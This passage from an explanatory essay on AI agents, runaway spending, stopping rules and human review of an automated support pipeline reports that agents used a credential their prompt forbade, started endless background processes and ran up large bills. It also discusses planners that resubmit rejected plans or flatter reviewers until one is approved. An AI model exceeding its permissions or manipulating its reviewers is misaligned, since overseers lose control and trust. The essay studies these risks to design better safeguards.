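The support pipeline can fail in the same way if customers who wait too long send their questions again. The services spend time answering the duplicates, so original tickets wait longer and more customers write again. A bigger surge in tickets can then leave the pipeline stuck with a high backlog, even after the number of new problems returns to normal.

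### Runaway AI agents

The best-documented case of runaway spending by an AI agent is from May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of an agent that asked to join DN42, a network run by hobbyists, in order to index it. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

The account includes a calculation of how long it would take to scan a block of DN42's addresses. No budget would be enough to scan the whole block, which contains more than 10³⁶ addresses. DN42 members also tried to waste the agent's network traffic and trap it in useless material, so its own decisions may not account for the whole bill. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, adds that the amount of the bill comes from the operator and that outsiders cannot check some of the original messages.

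A more expensive case is less well documented. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells a news report about a case study by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour trying to correct the record, which cost about $50,000. No attacker was involved. freeCodeCamp repeats two stories from 2025, including one in which a coding agent spent "between 16,000 USD and 50,000 USD" in five hours. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has established the real cost.

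Code analysis gives a better idea of how such failures arise. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 LLM agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects (fewer than 1% of the total). But the method finds only loops that are visible in the code, so it misses an agent that keeps trying sensible-looking steps without making progress.

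One of the confirmed loops keeps running as long as the model outputs another web search request. Every search makes the record longer. The model will usually stop requesting searches, but the code doesn't limit the number of searches or the running time.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that had access to email, a chat service and a file system. The agents got into conversations that consumed resources without ending. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. A limit on an agent's turns would not stop a process it had left running.

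### Budgets, backoff and stopping rules

Engineers have several ways to prevent escalation, and each limits something different:

| Remedy | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Total money, time or calls | Slow billing data, or a budget that refills itself |
| Exponential backoff | How often the system retries | The total number of retries |
| Hysteresis | How often the system changes strategy | Repeated use of a bad strategy |
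| Circuit breaker | Further calls after too many failures | Calls that succeed but achieve nothing |
| Stopping rule | Work that is finished or no longer worthwhile | Errors in judging success or progress |

A budget is the simplest protection against an impossible task, but it has to cover the whole loop. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave limits out, set them badly or put them in the wrong part of the program. The software also has to check the remaining budget before each call. According to Kelly, AWS's budget tool updates up to three times a day, which is too slow to stop an agent that spends $50,000 in an hour.

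It also matters who can refill the budget. A chief executive told Fortune (2026) that his AI account automatically added $1,000 whenever the balance ran out, and he did not notice the cost until he saw the total. The payment system did the same job as the support pipeline's automatic renewal service.

Exponential backoff doubles the wait after each failed attempt. A system that retries every minute makes 1,441 attempts in a day, counting the first. If it waits one minute, then two, then four, and so on, it makes 11. At $2 per attempt, backoff reduces the day's cost from $2,882 to $22. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, backoff gave the server time to clear its queue, but they preferred putting original requests ahead of retries, which avoids the extra waiting. They note that limiting the number of retries does not remove the risk of metastable failure, because many clients can still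 overload a server before they give up. Backoff also adds delay, so a planner that depends on the results may need a lower gain.

Hysteresis uses different thresholds for starting and stopping an action. The pipeline could switch to bulk replies above 300 tickets and return to individual replies only below 250. If the backlog can't change by more than 20 tickets per cycle, switches are at least 50/20 = 2.5 cycles apart. Eslami and Yu prove that a wide enough gap between the thresholds can satisfy their theorem.

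A circuit breaker blocks further calls after a set number of failures. It works quickly and doesn't require the model to detect that it is stuck. But an automatic safeguard is itself part of a feedback loop. AWS's health checks, meant to protect customers from broken equipment, took working equipment out of service when their readings became unreliable. AWS responded by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a failure. It also plans to limit incoming work in another system based on queue length.

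A stopping rule makes the system consider whether another attempt is worthwhile. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible, and each attempt at the others succeeds 20% of the time. A success is worth $20 and an attempt costs $2. After n failures, the probability that the task is possible is:

p = (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1)

The next attempt is worth making if p × 0.2 × $20 is more than $2, that is, if p is above 0.5. After nine failures, p is about 0.55, and after ten it is about 0.49, so the system should stop after ten. This rule uses the failures as evidence, but it depends on estimates that a company may not have and assumes that the monitor can detect success. freeCodeCamp's tutorial has developers define success before the loop starts and adds a circuit breaker in case the loop never reaches it.

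When an agent stops, a backup program or a person can take over the task, as in Vyas and Mercangöz's industrial controller. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a more gradual response based on the error budget, which is how much failure a service can have before its operators intervene. They would give an agent a similar budget for bad decisions and reduce its autonomy as it uses up that budget. Their evidence comes from public records of failures, tools and deployments rather than from a trial of this rule.

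The best combination for the support pipeline is probably a hard spending limit that only a person can raise, backoff for failed calls, and a stopping rule for each task. The spending limit matters most because it still works when the other rules depend on a mistaken judgment.

### Is growing resource use a sign of goal pursuit?

A rising bill doesn't necessarily show that a system is pursuing a goal, although many goals give a capable planner reason to acquire resources. In a retry storm, resource use grows even though no component plans to acquire anything, and much of the work no longer serves the original purpose. Once engineers clear the queue, the overload doesn't return unless another surge starts it, whereas a system trying to use more resources would increase its use again without one.

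A system's response to being blocked is better evidence of goal pursuit. The accounting agent apparently kept attempting the same kind of correction, which looks like poor control. When agents at the software company Improvado couldn't continue with their usual resources, they found a working credential on the computer and spent $1,768 through it in one night, although their prompt prohibited using that key. They changed their means to continue the same task, which is much closer to goal pursuit. However, this is the company's own account of one incident, and it doesn't show that the agents would have sought money or access without a task that needed it.

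An engineer could test the support pipeline by changing its situation and watching what it spends:

| Change | Poor control | Pursuit of the task |
|---|---|---|
| She reports that a database is permanently unavailable | It keeps calling the database | It looks for another source or stops |
| She provides a free tool that works equally well | It keeps using the paid tool | It switches to the free tool if it has reason to save money |
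| She solves all the outstanding tickets herself | Retries already in the queue keep running | It stops spending on those tickets |
| She blocks its paid account and leaves a harmless decoy credential | It repeats the rejected call | It may try the decoy |

She should repeat the tests, because an LLM may find the free tool on one run and miss it on another. She should also interpret the decoy test carefully, because a system that respects its permissions may persist at the task without touching the credential. If the system keeps collecting credentials after all the tickets are solved, it may have acquired a separate tendency to gather resources, or its instructions may tell it to prepare for future work.

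Poor control and goal pursuit can also occur together. With k = 1.2 and one cycle of delay, the pipeline still compares the backlog with 200 and tries to correct the difference, even as the swings grow. The engineer would fix the swings by reducing the gain or the delay. If the pipeline had used the decoy credential, she would also need to restrict its access to other accounts, because a limit on retries would not stop it from finding a new way to pay.

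## Whether human review between cycles prevents system-level agency

A company that doesn't want its support pipeline to run unattended can have a manager approve every plan. The services would count the tickets, write a plan for the next cycle and wait for her approval. The argument for this arrangement is that the services can no longer start the next cycle by themselves, so a person again decides whether to continue. The argument against it is that the manager may only be choosing how the pipeline gets back to 200 tickets. In that case, she is part of a larger system of people and services that keeps pursuing the same target.

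### Review as a gate

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley argues for keeping a person in the loop because it creates an opportunity to apply judgment based on what people care about. The support manager can notice things the count leaves out, such as a plan that closes login tickets without a reply. She can also ask whether the company still wants 200 open tickets. If the pipeline needs her approval every cycle, it can pursue the target only as long as she allows it.

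A consistent reviewer can even change the goal that the pipeline and reviewer pursue together. When the manager reopened 100 tickets in the earlier example, the pipeline with k = 0.5 falsely closed 35 tickets because it could solve only 120 per cycle cheaply. Suppose she now rejects every plan that includes false closures, and the planner replaces each with one that only solves tickets. After three cycles the excess is 40 tickets instead of 13, and the services have closed no unsolved tickets. Powers's test would show that the pipeline and the manager together protect solved tickets, even when this keeps the count off target.

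### Review as a component

This result depends on the manager applying the same standard every time. Suppose instead that she is busy and rejects a share q of the plans more or less at random. After a rejection, the services close only the expected arrivals, so the excess stays the same for that cycle. On average, the backlog rule becomes:

e(next) = (1 − (1 − q) × k) × e

With k = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the average excess falls from 80 tickets to 60, then 45, then about 34, just as it would with no reviewer and a gain of 0.25. The reviewer slows the pipeline's return to 200 but doesn't change that target, and she could stop the pipeline from moving toward it only by rejecting every plan.

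The planner may also respond to her rejections. To an orchestrator like SAP's, a rejected plan can look much like a failed step, which is a reason to write another plan for the same goal. Suppose the manager wrongly passes a bad plan 5% of the time, and the planner submits 20 versions of it. If her mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The reviewer's mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. She might recognize the seventh version of a plan she has already rejected, which would lower the probability that she eventually approves it, but the planner might also use her reasons to write versions she is more likely to accept. Limiting resubmissions helps in both cases. If her mistakes were independent and her error rate were 5%, the probability would be about 14% with three submissions. To do as well against 20 submissions, she would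 have to reduce her error rate to about 0.8%.

Drexler proposes a way to reduce the pressure on the reviewer. He distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result if the client accepts it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to the company, and the manager would accept it half the time if given an honest description and 90% of the time if given a flattering one. If the planner scores its advice by expected results, the honest description scores 5 and the flattering one scores 9, so the planner is pushed toward flattery. If it scores the advice by the plan's value once she accepts it, both descriptions score 10, so flattering her doesn't raise the score.

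Drexler warns that competition may still favor systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. Letting a planner resubmit rejected plans can also cause this problem, because the planner can use the record of accepted and rejected versions to learn which wording persuades the reviewer.

Whether a system with a human reviewer has system-level agency depends partly on where an observer draws its boundary. If the boundary includes the reviewer, a company whose staff approve plans for reaching a target of 200 tickets is itself pursuing that target, as it could have done before it used any AI. Most organizations work this way. Control depends on whether anyone in the system has both the authority and the information to change the target.

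### A plan every two minutes

Reviewing every plan also takes time. A pipeline that makes a plan every two minutes makes 720 a day. If each takes three minutes to review, the total is:

720 × 3 = 2,160 minutes, or 36 hours

Reviewing all 720 plans would take four and a half people working eight-hour shifts. A single reviewer could read 160, leaving 560 unread. The company can hire more reviewers, let some plans through without review, or make the pipeline wait for review. Waiting adds delay to the feedback loop, so the pipeline may also need a lower gain to avoid oscillating.

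Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may be able to criticize a machine in theory but understand what it is doing only long after the criticism could have helped. A driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall even though the brakes work. Wiener attributed much of the danger to people and machines operating on different time scales.

He also pointed out that human action is a feedback action, so the power to stop a machine is useless without information about when to stop it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles can be sound but the patient can't stand for lack of feedback about the body's position. A manager with a stop button and a two-line summary of each plan has a similar problem. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning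 that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given the machine the goal they actually want. For the support pipeline, this is a reason for the manager to spend less time reviewing the 720 plans and more time considering whether 200 open tickets is the right target.

### How carefully people review

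The assumed error rate of 5% is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before acting, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

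The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and they had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But its data from ordinary use suggest a similar habit. Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so even careful reviewers would approve a large share of them. But many users have stopped reviewing actions at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

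Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they aren't responding automatically, though it doesn't show that they reject the right plans. People seem to exercise more judgment over a whole approach than over its individual steps, which is a reason to ask them fewer, broader questions.

Older research suggests that a reviewer with an AI assistant may do worse than one without. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to warn of a problem, the people using it missed 41% of the events, while people working without an aid missed 3%. Because of this effect, called automation bias, a manager who reads an AI critic's report before choosing a plan may stop looking for faults that the critic didn't mention.

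The same article cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers spent longer with the agents, approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Better code could explain some of this change, so the study is weaker evidence of carelessness than the planted commands are.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company before and after it began using AI heavily. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company approached the target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times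 its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

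Management set the target in this case, and the reviewers could only accept or reject individual changes. When they couldn't keep up, the company changed how it reviewed code and kept the target, as the component view predicts. That may have been a reasonable decision, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues caution that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that they studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic.

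People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed.

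Users interrupted Claude more often to help with how it did a task than to change the goal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 5% changed the requirements. Users also give Claude instructions at the start of every turn, so the 5% figure doesn't show that they had lost control of the goal. The figures cover only one product, used mainly for programming, and Claude classified the reasons for the interruptions.

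### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler's 2019 report has useful terms for this change in the human role. People participate in a process when they act inside it, where they can delay it, as when they approve each plan in the support pipeline. They guide it by setting objectives, such as the target of 200, and assessing results. They monitor it by observing what it does, for example watching for false closures, so that they can intervene.

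Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, so a company can remove human participants to gain speed without giving up control. He makes this argument only about basic AI research, such as improving algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. He leaves aside the different concerns raised by applications that do. The support pipeline is one such application, and customers may already have lost their tickets by the time a monitor reports a bad plan. His argument extends to the pipeline only if monitoring is fast enough to prevent this or people can undo the pipeline's actions.

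In a 2026 mathematics project, people did little more than guide the work. Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small group of employees started the project, and the agents then worked largely on their own for 11 days. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. The agents shared a plan of smaller theorems and produced about six billion tokens of text.

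Lean checked the finished proof, and another program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. The second check addresses Wiener's concern, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would have been useless.

The project is good evidence that people can keep control of a goal without approving the plans for reaching it. The agents also pursued the goal persistently as a group and stopped when the task ended. But few tasks have such a precise goal and such a reliable test of success, and a failed attempt at a proof harms nobody. The support pipeline has no comparable test of whether it has helped a customer.

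### Whether competition removes the reviewer

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo predicts that efficiency will push people out of decisions they can't improve, and this applies to reviewers as well as to chief executives.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives a rough measure of what a reviewer adds. The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but would have interrupted every user dozens of times. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, although the customers who chose it may differ in other ways. A company comparing these figures would have little reason to keep paying people to approve individual commands.

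Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because strategic decisions differ from tactical ones. He accepts that speed will favor automatic control in tactical tasks such as missile defense and financial trading. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a strategy can provide for quick action. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades although it includes an immediate response to an attack. He argues that as AI systems take over higher-level decisions, the risk of a choice that people wouldn't want increases and the benefit of removing people from the decision shrinks.

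The evidence supports Ngo about people who approve routine steps, but we can infer little from it about people who choose goals. The choice between 200 open tickets and 300 with better replies depends partly on what the company's owners want, and a better planner can't settle that by planning. But a broad enough goal turns such choices into technical questions. If the owners want only the highest possible profit, the ticket target becomes a means to it, and an AI system may choose the target better than the support manager. She would then be in the same position as the person approving commands, and the only human decision left would be the owners' choice to maximize profit.

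### Four ways to arrange review

The company could have the manager review only some of the 720 plans, either a random 5% or those that an automated check flags (assumed to be 2% in the table). It could also give the goal an expiry date, as in the pipeline redrawn on Drexler's principles.

| Arrangement | Time required | If the manager does nothing | What she controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each plan | 36 hours a day | The pipeline stops | Which plans go ahead |
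| Check a random 5% of plans | 1 hour 48 minutes a day | The pipeline continues | Nothing directly, but she can find bad methods |
| Review flagged plans | About 43 minutes a day | Flagged plans wait and the rest go ahead | Which flagged plans go ahead |
| Let the goal expire on Friday unless she renews it | One decision a week | The pipeline stops on Friday | Whether the goal continues, and what it is |

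Sampling is a poor defense against a single disastrous plan, which has a 95% chance of escaping review. It works better against a bad method that the pipeline uses repeatedly. If the method appears in 30 plans a day, the chance that the manager reads at least one of them that day is about 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Sampling also lets the company estimate how often its plans are bad, as long as the planner can't predict which ones the manager will read.

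Reviewing only exceptions saves the most time in daily operation, but it depends on the automated check to flag the right actions. The check in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so a person who saw only flagged commands would never have seen those. In Anthropic's design, when the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to requesting human approval if Claude can't make progress. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

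Of the four, only expiry gives the manager regular control of the reference. The other three filter plans, and a pipeline can pass every filter while pursuing a target that nobody wants any longer. Requiring approval for each plan also stops the pipeline if she does nothing, but she would have to make 720 decisions a day to keep it running, and none of them would be about the target. Renewal can become a reflex too, and if she clicks "renew" every Friday without reading anything, she provides no more of a check than the automatic renewal service. The form should make her enter the target again and show her the results of the sampled plans, including how many customers say their problem is solved.

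The pipeline could sensibly combine a goal that expires, human review of flagged plans, and a small random sample to find what the automated check misses. In Anthropic's view, requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells such an agent and benefits from looser rules, but He and colleagues' results and the 36 hours of daily review also support this view.

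### Testing whether review changes the goal

The company could find out what the manager's review contributes by having a program take over her low-risk plans for a few weeks and reject them at random, at her usual rate. If the backlog and the number of false closures stay the same, her review has only been reducing the gain. At an approval rate of 97%, random rejections would lower the gain from 0.5 to 0.485, which nobody would notice. If false closures increase, she has been protecting something that the count leaves out.

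This test shows whether she affects the means. To find out whether she affects the reference, she could wait until the backlog reaches 300, reject the next plan and explain that the company now wants to keep 300 tickets open and spend longer on each reply. Her review has changed the reference if later plans, including those from a newly started planner, aim for 300 without further rejections. But if every cycle she has to reject another plan to cut the backlog to 200, she is holding it at 300 herself, and it will start to fall as soon as someone else approves the plans.
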